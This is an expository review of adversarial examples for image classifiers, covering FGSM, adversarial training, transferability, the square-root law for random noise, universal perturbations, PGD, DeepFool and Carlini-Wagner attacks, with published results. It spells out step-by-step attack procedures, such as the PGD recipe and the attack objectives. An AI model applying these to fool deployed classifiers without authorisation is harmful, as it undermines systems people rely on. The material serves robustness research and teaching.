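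The paper's error rates are for smaller images. The softmax classifier in the table below is a linear classifier whose scores go through the softmax function. Confidence is the average probability the model gave to its wrong answers.

| Test set and model | ε | Error under FGSM | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, softmax classifier | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| MNIST, maxout network | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
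| CIFAR-10, convolutional maxout network | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The CIFAR-10 budget isn't directly comparable with the others, because the experimenters rescaled the images to give the pixel values a standard deviation of about 0.5. They also trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. The pattern of signs in its weights doesn't look related to 3s or 7s to a person.

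Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of a 4 along the adversarial direction and plotted a maxout network's ten class scores as ε ran from negative to positive values. The scores followed nearly straight lines with a few bends. The network was right only in a narrow range around the original image. Beyond that, it gave stable wrong answers over a wide, continuous range of ε, which is further evidence that adversarial examples don't lie in tiny pockets. The plot shows only one image and one network, however. For ImageNet classifiers, *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples* notes that the step lengths that produce an adversarial example from a given image can form several separate intervals.

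A less linear classifier should react differently, and a radial basis function (RBF) network did. This kind of network is confident only near certain stored points. A shallow RBF network misclassified 55.4% of the FGSM images made with ε = 0.25, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unchanged images. It was also a poor classifier. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried to build deeper models with enough of this kind of nonlinearity to resist the attack, the models had high error rates even on their training images. They suspected that making a network easy to train conflicts with making it resistant to adversarial examples.

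*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) tested FGSM on Inception v3, a successor to GoogLeNet, with budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. The error rate was between 63% and 69%, compared with about 22% on unchanged images, so a single step fools the network on many photographs, as it fooled GoogLeNet on the panda, but far from all. The error rate was also nearly constant across budgets, which suggests that the linear approximation has limits. If the network were linear, a budget 16 times as large would change its scores 16 times as much, and the error rate should climb steeply.

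### Training on adversarial examples and on noise

If a classifier fails on slightly changed images, an obvious remedy is to add slightly changed images to its training set. Goodfellow and colleagues compared images changed by FGSM with images changed at random. Their training objective for FGSM was

½ J(x) + ½ J(x + ε sign(∇ₓJ(x))),

the average of the loss on the clean image and the loss on its adversarial version. They recomputed the perturbation throughout training, so that the examples always targeted the current weights.

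For a linear classifier with two classes, one can write the effect of the adversarial term exactly. Let w be the list of weights and s the score of an image, positive when the classifier is right. The worst perturbation lowers s by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, so the loss becomes

ln(1 + e^(ε‖w‖₁ − s)).

In the 10,000-input example, ε‖w‖₁ is 1.96, and training behaves as if every image's score were 1.96 lower than it is. The classifier can reduce the loss by raising its scores on the training images or by reducing the total size of its weights. Once an image's score is well above 1.96, the extra loss almost disappears, whereas ordinary weight decay continues to penalise the weights. A linear classifier has limited room to improve because, unlike a network with enough units in a hidden layer, it can't be constant around each training image and still give different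 images different scores.

A maxout network trained on MNIST in the ordinary way misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images. Adversarial training reduced the error rate to 17.9%. Accuracy on unchanged digits also improved. An earlier, smaller network had an error rate of 0.94% on them, and the final network, which was larger and trained on adversarial examples, averaged 0.782% over five runs.

For the control experiments, Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks on images with random noise of the same max norm. Each network then faced FGSM images:

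| Changes to the training images | Error on FGSM images | Confidence in mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| ε added or subtracted at random at each pixel | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| A random amount between −ε and ε added to each pixel | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| FGSM | 17.9% | 81.4% |

Random noise made almost no difference. One kind of noise changed each pixel by plus or minus ε, the same amount as an FGSM perturbation, so the benefit of FGSM can't come from changing the pixels by that amount.

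Goodfellow and colleagues explain this by noting that the expected dot product between the noise and the gradient is zero. To a first approximation, that dot product is the change in the loss, so the average noisy image is no harder for the network than the clean one, and many are easier. With many pixels, the individual dot products also stay close to zero, so random noise rarely produces a much harder image. In the 10,000-input example, random noise leaves almost every score between 1.44 and 1.56, while the sign step produces a score of −0.46. Training on the noisy copies therefore teaches the classifier almost nothing about the image on which it fails.

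Kurakin and colleagues repeated the comparison on ImageNet in 2016, using Inception v3 and perturbations of up to 16/255. The table gives accuracy rather than error. The two successful methods take a targeted sign step, toward either a random class or the class with the lowest predicted probability.

| Changes to the training images | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under FGSM, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
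| None | 76.8% | 36.7% |
| Random signs | 76.5% | 32.7% |
| Random normal noise | 76.6% | 31.8% |
| Step towards a random class | 76.4% | 72.5% |
| Step towards the least likely class | 76.3% | 72.2% |

The networks trained with random noise did slightly worse under attack than the one trained only on clean images, so noise training failed on more than small images of digits.

When Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on FGSM examples, it classified 83.2% of attacked images correctly but only 74.9% of clean ones. They call this label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, and the network can learn to recognise the label from the resulting pattern. They then checked the adversarially trained MNIST network from 2014 and found at most 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images, too few to explain the fall in its error rate to 17.9%.

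The 17.9% error rate was also measured under a single gradient step, and later attacks with repeated steps were much harder to resist. According to Wiyatno and colleagues, later research found that the apparent robustness from single-step training came mostly from gradient masking, in which adversarial examples still exist but the network's gradient is no longer useful for finding them. Goodfellow and colleagues also attacked the trained network with images computed on the original network, which don't depend on the trained network's gradient. The error rate was 19.6%, close to 17.9%, so at least part of the improvement on MNIST seems to have been real.

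### Similar weights and transfer

The linear explanation also suggests why images made to fool one network fool another. A perturbation can fool the second network if it has a positive dot product with that network's gradient and is long enough, even if it doesn't point exactly along the gradient.

Suppose a second linear classifier also has 10,000 weights of size 0.05 and gives the image a score of 1.5, and that 90% of its weights have the same sign as the first classifier's. The sign step computed from the first classifier lowers the second one's score by 1.57, just enough to change the prediction. If only 75% of the signs agree, the score falls by 0.98 and the attack fails, but doubling the step size to 2/255 makes it succeed. This fits Szegedy and colleagues' finding that larger perturbations transferred much better. If the two sets of signs were unrelated, the perturbation would work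 no better than random noise.

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained on the same task have similar weights because they all resemble the linear classifier trained on the same data. That classifier learns much the same weights from different parts of the data, because learning algorithms generalise. If this is right, different models should also tend to make the same mistake on an adversarial example.

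To test this hypothesis, Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples on a deep maxout network and gave them to a shallow softmax classifier and a shallow RBF network. Among the examples that fooled the maxout network, the softmax classifier gave the same wrong class 54.6% of the time and the RBF network 16.0%. These figures depend heavily on how often each model makes mistakes, so the researchers also looked only at examples that both models got wrong. On those, the softmax classifier agreed with the maxout network 84.6% of the time and the RBF network 54.3%. The maxout network's mistakes were thus closer to those of the softmax classifier, which is linear, as the hypothesis predicts. The RBF network also agreed with the softmax classifier on 53.6% of their joint mistakes, which the researchers attribute to a strong linear component in the RBF network. They do not claim that the hypothesis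 explains every mistake.

They also combined twelve maxout networks, each trained from a different random start, to see whether averaging would cancel out errors specific to individual networks, but it hardly did. The ensemble misclassified 91.1% of images designed to fool all twelve networks together, and 87.9% of images designed to fool only one.

Kurakin and colleagues found weaker transfer between the ImageNet classifiers they tested in 2016. Between 47% and 59% of the FGSM images that fooled one network at ε = 16/255 also fooled another.

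In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured how much the adversarial examples of two MNIST networks overlap. For a typical digit, they found about 44 mutually perpendicular perturbations, each with an L2 norm of at most 5, that fooled the first network. About 25 of these also fooled the second. Random combinations of these perturbations fooled the second network 89% of the time, so the shared adversarial examples fill a region with many dimensions. For a pair of convolutional networks, the numbers were only about 15 and 2. They also measured how far apart two networks' boundaries were along the adversarial direction. The first boundary was on average 1.64 from the image, and the second was only 0.32 from the first.

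But models can have similar boundaries without having similar gradients. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples* reports that the gradients of different ImageNet networks are nearly perpendicular, even though the networks' boundaries are well aligned and adversarial examples transfer between them. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the networks have learned the same weights. Adversarial examples also don't always transfer between two accurate models that are both vulnerable. Tramèr and colleagues constructed a variant of MNIST on which they don't transfer between a linear model and a quadratic one.

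## 2015 to 2016: how much farther the boundary lies in a random direction

In the classifier with 10,000 inputs, random signs typically moved the score only a hundredth as far as the signs of the gradient did. That calculation assumed a linear score and weights of equal size. In *Robustness of classifiers* (2016), Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard replaced it with a general rule about L2 distance. If the nearest point of the decision boundary is a distance r from an image with d pixel values, the boundary is typically about r√d away in a random direction. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard had established such a relation for linear classifiers in 2015, and the 2016 paper extended it to nonlinear classifiers whose boundaries are nearly flat.

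### Deriving the square-root law

Suppose the boundary near an image is flat. Let n be the unit normal, a list of d numbers with length 1 that points along the shortest route to the boundary. Let v be a random direction, also of length 1. Moving the image a distance t along v brings it closer to the boundary by t times the dot product v·n. It arrives when this product equals r, so

t = r / (v·n).

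The typical size of v·n follows from symmetry. If we rotate the coordinate axes so that n points along the first one, v·n becomes the first coordinate of v. Rotation doesn't change lengths or angles, and v is still equally likely to point in any direction. The squares of its d coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages 1/d. The dot product is therefore typically about 1/√d in size, with either sign, and t is about r√d.

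The factor √d is 28 for an MNIST digit, 55 for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 388 for a 224 by 224 colour image. For the 224 by 224 image, the angle between a random direction and the shortest route to the boundary is typically within 0.15° of a right angle, so almost all of a random move runs parallel to the boundary.

Fawzi and colleagues call this a "blessing of dimensionality", because a classifier can withstand random noise even on an image very close to the boundary. The same factor applies to good and bad classifiers. If training pushes a flat boundary twice as far away, both distances double and their ratio stays the same. The law therefore explains how a classifier can resist random noise when the boundary is near, but not why the boundary is so near.

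### The wide spread for a single random line

The distance r√d is only a typical value. For large d, v·n multiplied by √d closely follows the standard normal distribution, which has its peak at zero. Many directions are therefore so nearly parallel to the boundary that they reach it only after a huge distance, and half of all directions lead away from it. For a 224 by 224 colour image and a single flat boundary, the chance that random noise carries the image across is as follows:

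| Length of the noise | Chance of crossing |
|---|---|
| 100r | 1 in 19,000 |
| 200r | 2.6% |
| 388r | 16% |
| 1,000r | 35% |

The chance never exceeds 50%, however long the noise.

Fawzi and colleagues use a slightly different measure. They draw a random line through the image and take the distance to the boundary in whichever direction reaches it first. For the same image and boundary, the median is 575r, and the middle 90% of lines range from 198r to about 6,200r. The mean is infinite because lines nearly parallel to the boundary reach it only very far away. The paper's proof gives a wider range than this exact calculation. For a linear classifier with two classes, it guarantees that at least 90% of lines reach the boundary between 0.31r√d and 33r√d from the image.

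### The best direction in a random subspace

Now suppose an attacker may combine m random directions freely but can't use any others. These combinations form a subspace of m dimensions. The best move within it follows the shadow (the projection) of n on the subspace. By the same rotation argument, the squared length of this shadow is the sum of m of the d squared coordinates, which averages m/d. The distance to the boundary is therefore about

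r√(d/m).

Setting m to 1 gives the law for a random line, and setting it to d gives the shortest distance, r. For a 224 by 224 colour image, the factors in between are:

| Dimensions available to the attacker | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|
| 1 | 388r |
| 10 | 123r |
| 100 | 39r |
| 1,505 (1%) | 10r |
| 15,053 (10%) | 3.2r |
| 150,528 (all) | r |

Searching only 1% of the dimensions still finds a perturbation just 10 times as long as the shortest one, which may be too faint to notice. A classifier that is highly vulnerable to the shortest perturbation is therefore also vulnerable to noise that Fawzi and colleagues call "overwhelmingly random and only mildly adversarial". Searching more dimensions also makes the distance more predictable, because a sum of many squares stays close to its average. With 250 dimensions or more, the guaranteed range narrows from between 0.31 and 33 times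 the typical distance to between about 0.9 and 1.14 times.

An attacker can also pick a random subset of pixel values and change only those. *How Many Dimensions Are Required To Find an Adversarial Example* (2023) used this design to attack an ImageNet network with repeated gradient steps on 10,000 images. If the boundary is flat, an attacker limited to 1% of the pixel values needs about ten times the usual L2 budget, as before. The factor is about 100 for a max-norm budget, which limits each pixel value separately, because 1% of the pixel values contribute only about 1% of the total effect.

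### How flat the boundary has to be

A random move travels far along the boundary before crossing it, so even a gentle bend could make the calculation inaccurate. To measure the bending, Fawzi and colleagues take each point on the boundary between two classes and find the largest ball on each side that touches the point without crossing the boundary. The smallest radius found anywhere on the boundary is q, and the curvature is κ = 1/q. A flat boundary has room for balls of any size, so its curvature is zero.

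The law holds approximately for a nonlinear classifier if

κr ≤ (0.2/ζ)(m/d),

where ζ is a constant that allows for the randomness of the subspace and is close to 1 when m is large. With ζ = 1, the radius q must be at least 5(d/m)r.

A short calculation shows why the condition has this form. The shortest move to the boundary within the subspace is about R = r√(d/m) long and mostly parallel to the boundary. Over that distance, a sphere of radius q departs from its tangent plane by about R²/(2q). At the smallest permitted radius, this is r/10, so the curvature shifts the boundary by only a tenth of the image's shortest distance to it. Under this condition, Fawzi and colleagues prove that the distance within the subspace stays between 0.875 and 1.45 times the prediction, apart from the spread due to the random choice of subspace.

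For a search of 1% of the dimensions of a 224 by 224 image, the balls need a radius of about 550r. For a single random line, the requirement is unrealistic. For the theorem to hold 80% of the time, ζ is nearly 1,100 and the radius has to be about 800 million times r. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Fawzi and colleagues note that a weaker one is enough if something is known about the boundary's shape.

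The condition applies only to boundaries between pairs of classes, and only to classes whose boundaries are near enough to matter. It doesn't apply to the corners where two such boundaries meet, which even a linear classifier has. The theorem also assumes smooth boundaries. A ReLU network's boundary consists of flat pieces with creases between them, and no ball can touch a crease from the inside. Strictly speaking, then, the theorem doesn't cover the most common networks, and only measurements can show whether the law works for them.

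### Measured and predicted distances

Fawzi and colleagues tested four networks, using 1,000 random samples for each network and subspace size. For every sample, they drew a new random subspace and searched for the shortest perturbation within it and the shortest without restriction. They divided the first perturbation's length by the second's, then by √(d/m). A result of 1 means the distance matched the law exactly.

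| Network and images | m/d = 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/36 | 1/64 | 1/100 | Standard deviation at 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 0.34 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 0.19 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.04 | 0.06 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.04 | 0.08 |

The averages are all within 10% of the prediction. The standard deviations also behave as the theory suggests. Results vary a lot from one subspace to another on MNIST, where one hundredth of an image's dimensions is only about eight, and less on ImageNet, where it is about 1,500.

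The table doesn't include a single random line, because its smallest subspaces have a hundredth of the full number of dimensions. But Fawzi and colleagues give an example that does. They perturbed a photograph of a cauliflower in three ways, each of which made VGG-F label it "artichoke". The random noise, which follows a single line, was plainly visible. The best perturbation from a ten-dimensional random subspace was much fainter, as the factor of 1/√10 implies, and the unrestricted one was fainter still.

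In a second demonstration, they built a subspace from the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", moved and resized at random, with d/m equal to 228. Under the law, the boundary in this subspace should be about 15 times the shortest distance away. They found a combination of these words that changed the prediction to "pineapple" and was too faint to see in the altered picture. The subspace wasn't truly random, so the law seems to hold even when the choice of directions has some structure.

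### Slices through pixel space

Another check is to draw the boundary on a flat map of a slice through pixel space. The original image is at the centre, and each other point is that image moved by a different combination of two perpendicular directions. The colour of each point shows the class the classifier predicts.

The square-root law predicts that maps will look very different depending on their axes. If both axes are random, the boundary is typically about r√(d/2) away, which is 39r for a CIFAR-10 image and 274r for a 224 by 224 photograph. A map that extends 20r from the centre should usually show only one class. If one axis follows the shortest route to the boundary, the boundary should appear at a distance r, as a nearly straight line parallel to the other, random axis. Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, presented adversarial and random maps made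 with Warde-Farley and Papernot, and captioned the random ones "Adversarial examples are not noise".

Fawzi and colleagues plotted slices of the input space for three classifiers, with one adversarial and one random axis. Near the randomly chosen test images, the boundaries bent very little except at the corners where two of them met. They estimated the curvature from the lines in one slice and found that the condition held for subspaces with as few as a thousandth of the dimensions. But a boundary can look straight in a slice while bending sharply in a direction outside it. They acknowledge that they didn't measure the boundary's curvature κ itself, which is hard to estimate in so many dimensions.

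### Noise around adversarial images

In *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, Tabacof and Valle (2015) started from the other side of the boundary, adding random noise to adversarial images to see how easily the wrong label would disappear.

They used a linear classifier and a convolutional network on MNIST, and OverFeat, which came fourth in the 2013 ImageNet classification contest. For each classifier, they made 125 adversarial images with the L-BFGS search of 2013. They then added Gaussian noise, with a variance between 1/32 and 32 times that of the adversarial distortion, to each adversarial image and its original, and repeated every test 100 times.

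Removing the adversarial images' wrong labels completely took noise considerably stronger than the original distortion, especially for OverFeat. The unaltered images were much more stable than the adversarial ones. Individual images differed widely from these averages, and with OverFeat an image nearly always kept its label in all 100 repetitions or lost it in all 100.

The square-root law suggests why OverFeat's adversarial images were so stable. OverFeat has 146,523 inputs, so noise as long as the original perturbation typically moves an image only 1/383 of r towards or away from the boundary. If the search had overshot a flat boundary by 1% of r, fewer than one noisy copy in 10,000 would cross back, compared with about 39% on MNIST.

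This calculation also shows that the method can fail to detect that an adversarial region is very thin in a few directions, because noise has only a tiny component in any given direction. The probes do rule out isolated points and regions that are thin in most directions. Following the adversarial direction gives better evidence about thickness, and when researchers did so in 2013 and 2014, the wrong answers generally persisted.

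Tabacof and Valle were not convinced that linearity explained adversarial examples. The linear MNIST classifier seemed no more vulnerable than the convolutional network, even though it was the weaker classifier.

### One perturbation for most images

The shortest routes to the boundary differ from image to image but have much in common. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Universal adversarial perturbations* by finding single perturbations that each change the predictions for most images. If the routes were unrelated, a perturbation made for one image would work no better on another than a random one.

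Their algorithm starts with an empty perturbation and goes through a set of images one by one. If the perturbation already changes an image's label, the algorithm moves on. Otherwise it finds the smallest additional change that takes the perturbed image across the boundary, adds this to the perturbation, and brings the total back within the size limit. It repeatedly goes through the set until the perturbation changes the labels of a chosen share of the images.

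Perturbations computed from 10,000 training images, with a max-norm limit of 10 on the 0 to 255 scale, changed the labels of 78% to 94% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, depending on which of six networks they targeted. The algorithm had not used any of these images. With only 500 training images, fewer than one per class, it produced a perturbation that fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation images. A perturbation made for VGG-19 fooled each of the other five networks at least 53% of the time.

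Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared a universal perturbation with random vectors of the same length on CaffeNet. The L2 norm was 2,000, about 4% of the average image's norm of 50,000. The universal perturbation fooled the network on 85% of the images, and the random vectors on 10%. The researchers estimate r√d, the length random noise needs to fool the network, at about 20,000 for most images, so r, the length of the shortest perturbation that fools it, is roughly 50. The universal perturbation is thus about 40 times as long as the shortest perturbation for a typical image, but a tenth as long as random noise would have to be.

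*Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) repeated the comparison on a smaller collection of photographs, VOC2012, and found a smaller gap. Its universal perturbation fooled 40% of the images at a norm of 2,000, while a random vector needed a norm of 10,000 to fool as many.

To explain the effect, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues collected the shortest perturbations for many images, rescaled them to length 1, and found that a small set of directions captured most of them. They found no such set when they repeated the calculation on random vectors. They then drew a random vector of length 2,000 from the subspace spanned by the 100 most important directions. It fooled CaffeNet on nearly 38% of new images, compared with 10% for a vector drawn from all of pixel space.

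The square-root law also roughly predicts the 38% success rate in the 100-dimensional subspace. If an image's shortest route to the boundary lies entirely within that subspace, a random vector of length 2,000 from it typically has a component of 2,000/√100 = 200 along the route. This is easily enough to cross a boundary 50 away if the vector points the right way, which gives a success rate of about 40%. The close agreement is partly luck, since the shortest routes don't lie entirely within the subspace. In the full pixel space the typical component is only 5, so the 10% of images that noise did affect were presumably much closer to a boundary than most.

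Going through the training images in a different order produced a different universal perturbation, and the cosine of the angle between any two of five such perturbations for GoogLeNet was at most 0.1. Most of the altered images ended up in a few classes, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspect occupy large regions of pixel space. Training VGG-F further on images that contained universal perturbations helped only a little. A newly computed perturbation still fooled it 76% of the time, down from 94%, and more rounds of training brought no further improvement.

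### Fifty perpendicular directions

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured how many different directions lead from an image to the boundary over a short distance. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the prediction, then the shortest one perpendicular to it, then the shortest one perpendicular to both, and so on. They found 50 such directions for every image and stopped there, so the true number may be higher.

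Tramèr and colleagues had earlier reported about 44 perpendicular perturbations for a typical MNIST digit, but they clipped the altered images to valid pixel values, which changes a perturbation's direction. When Paiton and colleagues repeated the procedure on 100 digits, no pair of clipped perturbations was still exactly perpendicular. Their own search avoids this flaw by keeping pixel values valid from the start.

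The table shows the accuracy of two networks when the perturbation follows the first or the tenth direction. One network had ordinary training, and the other had adversarial training with an L2 budget of 0.5. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a perturbation of length 0.25 typically changes each value by about one 8-bit unit.

| L2 length | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st | Adversarially trained, 10th |
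|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 95.3% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| 0.1 | 51.4% | 83.8% | 86.3% | 90.8% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 79.9% | 90.8% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.3% | 73.6% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 2.7% | 17.3% |

A perturbation of 0.25 along the tenth direction fooled the ordinary network on almost nine tenths of the images it had classified correctly. The perturbations became noticeable to the eye only beyond the fiftieth direction, compared with about the twentieth for the adversarially trained network.

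Paiton and colleagues also measured the distance to the boundary along 100 random combinations of these adversarial directions, for subspaces of up to 50 dimensions. The distance grew smoothly and slowly as they added dimensions, and most of the growth came from the first few. In a minority of cases, the boundary was much farther away between two adversarial directions than along either of them. The averages exclude every direction in which the boundary lay beyond the valid pixel range, which was up to 60% of directions for the ordinary network. Since distant boundaries are more likely to be out of range, the published averages are probably too low.

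These random combinations differ from random noise because every one lies within the adversarial subspace. Noise drawn from all 3,072 dimensions typically has only about 13% of its length in a given 50-dimensional subspace.

A flat boundary could not produce 50 such directions. Once the search has used the shortest route to a flat boundary, every direction perpendicular to that route runs parallel to the boundary and cannot reach it. A linear classifier with ten classes has nine boundaries around each image's class, so the search would run out of directions after at most nine. The boundaries of these networks must therefore bend, which seems to contradict the straight lines in the 2016 slices.

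The curvature measurements resolve most of this conflict. Paiton and colleagues replaced the networks' ReLU units with smooth ones so that curvature was well defined, then measured it at boundary points around 50 images. The boundary curved notably more within the adversarial subspaces than within random ones. A slice with a random axis, or an attack restricted to a random subspace, would miss most of that curvature. This is consistent with the square-root law's accuracy in the tests on LeNet and VGG, even though the boundary is far from flat in the directions that matter most to an attacker.

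Adversarial training moved the boundary farther from the images and made it flatter. In a comparison of a ResNet-50 with a larger WideResNet, the type of training affected distance and curvature much more than the architecture did. On MNIST the trends were largely the same, but the search was harder and found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the digits.

### What remains of the pocket conjecture

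Paiton and colleagues conclude that their results contradict the idea that adversarial examples are isolated. The misclassified inputs around a typical CIFAR-10 image form a large, connected region that comes close to the image in at least 50 perpendicular directions, which is hard to describe as scattered tiny pockets.

Szegedy and colleagues had proposed that adversarial examples lie in pockets of extremely low probability, partly because random noise so rarely caused an error. But under the square-root law, errors from noise can be just as rare when the wrong class fills an enormous region, as long as the region's boundary is nearly flat in most directions. For example, if the boundary is flat and everything beyond it, half of the whole space, belongs to the wrong class, noise a hundred times longer than the shortest route to the boundary will still cross it only about once in 19,000 attempts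 on a 224 by 224 image.

The other half of the conjecture, that adversarial examples lie near virtually every test image, has held up well for networks with ordinary training. The law also doesn't cover ordinary photographs, which differ from one another by large, structured changes rather than by noise. It therefore doesn't explain why photographs so rarely fall on the wrong side of boundaries that pass so close to them.

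## 2016 to 2026: repeated gradient steps, and training against them

FGSM computes the gradient once, at the original image, and uses it for the whole step. That works for a linear score, whose gradient is the same everywhere. On a curved score, the gradient may point in a different direction by the end of the step. An attack can correct for this by taking a short step, recomputing the gradient and repeating. Kurakin and colleagues introduced this method in 2016, and repeated steps have since become the standard way to test classifiers and to train robust ones.

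### Where a single step goes wrong

Suppose two pixels of an image change by a and b, in 8-bit units, and the score of the correct class minus the score of the best wrong class is

s = 0.9 − a/16 − b/80 + ab/80.

The classifier is right as long as s is positive. The last term makes the score curved, because the effect of each pixel now depends on the other pixel's value.

With a budget of 8/255, a and b must lie between −8 and 8. At the original image, raising either pixel lowers the score, so FGSM raises both by 8. But then the last term adds 0.8, and the score rises from 0.9 to 1.1, making the classifier more confident in the correct answer. FGSM would fail with any other budget too, because the score along its path never falls below 0.79. Yet raising the first pixel by 8 and lowering the second by 8 gives a score of −0.3, so an adversarial example does exist within the budget.

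Steps of 2/255 find it. In this table, the pixels start at 150 and 100:

| Step | First pixel | Second pixel | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 150 | 100 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 152 | 102 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 154 | 100 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 156 | 98 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 158 | 96 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 158 | 94 | −0.13 |
| 6 | 158 | 92 | −0.30 |

The attack first raises the second pixel to 102, following the original gradient. By then the first pixel has risen by more than one unit, which reverses the second pixel's effect on the score, so the attack follows the new gradient and lowers the second pixel. It ends at 92, whereas FGSM would have moved it to 108. The first pixel keeps rising until its fifth step, which would take it to 160. That is outside the budget, so the attack sets it back to 158.

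Kurakin and colleagues write the procedure as

x₀ = x, xₙ₊₁ = clip(xₙ + α sign(∇ₓJ(xₙ))),

where α is the step size and "clip" moves each pixel to the nearest value that is within ε of the original and between 0 and 255. They used steps of one unit. The number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which is 10 for a budget of 8.

"Adversarial examples in the physical world" compared repeated gradient steps with FGSM on Inception v3, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Raising the perturbation limit ε hardly helped FGSM until ε passed 32. Accuracy then fell towards zero, but by then the perturbation had made the pictures unrecognisable to people too. Repeated steps fooled the network more often at every ε below 48 and left the image's content intact. A targeted version, which steps towards the class with the lowest predicted probability, caused errors on most images even when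 ε was fairly small.

### Projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started the same kind of search from random points. This is the attack that researchers now usually mean by projected gradient descent (PGD), although it climbs the loss rather than descending it. With a max-norm budget, it works as follows:

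1. Add a random number between −ε and ε to every pixel value.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current point.
3. Move every pixel value by the step size α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Project the result back into the budget: set any value that is more than ε from its original to the nearest allowed value.
5. Clip the result to the valid range, so that no value is below 0 or above 1.
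6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a fixed number of times.
7. Start again from a new random point, as often as time permits, and keep the result with the highest loss.

Steps 4 and 5 apply separate limits. With a budget of 8/255, a pixel with the value 100 may move between 92 and 108, but a pixel with the value 3 may move only between 0 and 11, because pixel values can't be negative. With an L2 budget, the attack steps along the gradient itself, and the projection shortens the whole perturbation if it exceeds the budget.

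Restarts help because a search that only moves to raise the loss can get stuck. In the two-pixel example, a run that starts at a = −4 and b = 6 ends at a = −8 and b = 8. No small step from there raises the loss, but the score is still 0.5 and the prediction is correct. The search has to start elsewhere to find the error. Without step 1, every restart would follow the same path.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images to test how much the starting point matters for real networks. The end points were far apart, and the perturbations that led to them were nearly perpendicular to one another, but their losses were almost the same. Some of the perturbations had a negative dot product with the gradient at the original image, so a step along that gradient would have led away from them.

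Mądry and colleagues conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find a much higher loss than PGD does. A network that resists PGD should then resist all such attacks. They conceded that isolated points with a far higher loss might exist, but thought gradient methods would rarely find them.

### Searching for the smallest change

PGD looks for the highest loss within a budget:

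maximise loss(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The L-BFGS search of 2013 had a different goal, the smallest change that succeeds. In its untargeted form, that is

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to class(x + r) ≠ class(x).

For each image, a search within a fixed budget ε shows only whether it found a change that fools the classifier. Searching for the smallest such change instead gives a distance for each image. The share of images whose distance exceeds ε is the robust accuracy at ε, so one set of distances gives the robust accuracy at every budget.

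Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, solved the second problem with repeated linear approximations. For two classes separated by the sign of a score f, each move is

r = −f(x) ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖₂².

This is the shortest move to the boundary if f is linear. For the cat-and-dog classifier with two pixels, the move is (−0.024, 0.032), which reaches the boundary in one step of length 0.04. If f is curved, the first move falls short or overshoots, so DeepFool recomputes the gradient and moves again until the prediction changes. With more than two classes, it estimates the distance to each boundary and moves toward the nearest one. Finally, it lengthens the total perturbation by 2% to make sure the image crosses the boundary.

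The table gives the average L2 length of the perturbations as a share of the image's own length:

| Network and images | DeepFool | FGSM | L-BFGS search |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 20% | 100% | 25% |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 2.3% | 12% | 2.4% |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.27% | 3.5% | not tested |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.19% | 4.7% | not tested |

On the CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool took about a second per image, while the L-BFGS search took more than 50 seconds to find perturbations of nearly the same size. The comparison with FGSM is less fair because FGSM is designed for the max norm, not L2, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave it a single budget large enough to fool 90% of the images, which is more than many of them needed. They also noticed that on some datasets FGSM could not fool every image at any budget, as in the two-pixel example.

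Carlini and Wagner returned to the penalty method of 2013 with a different penalty. For a target class t, their L2 attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · max(best other score − score of t, −κ).

The scores are taken before the softmax. While another class leads, the second term is positive, and reducing it moves the image towards t. Once t leads by κ, the term stops falling, and only the perturbation's length is left to reduce. Setting κ to 0 gives the closest adversarial example, and a larger κ gives a more confident error. Because c multiplies the penalty here, the attacker usually wants the smallest c that succeeds. To keep the pixels valid, Carlini and Wagner write the altered image as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and search over w.

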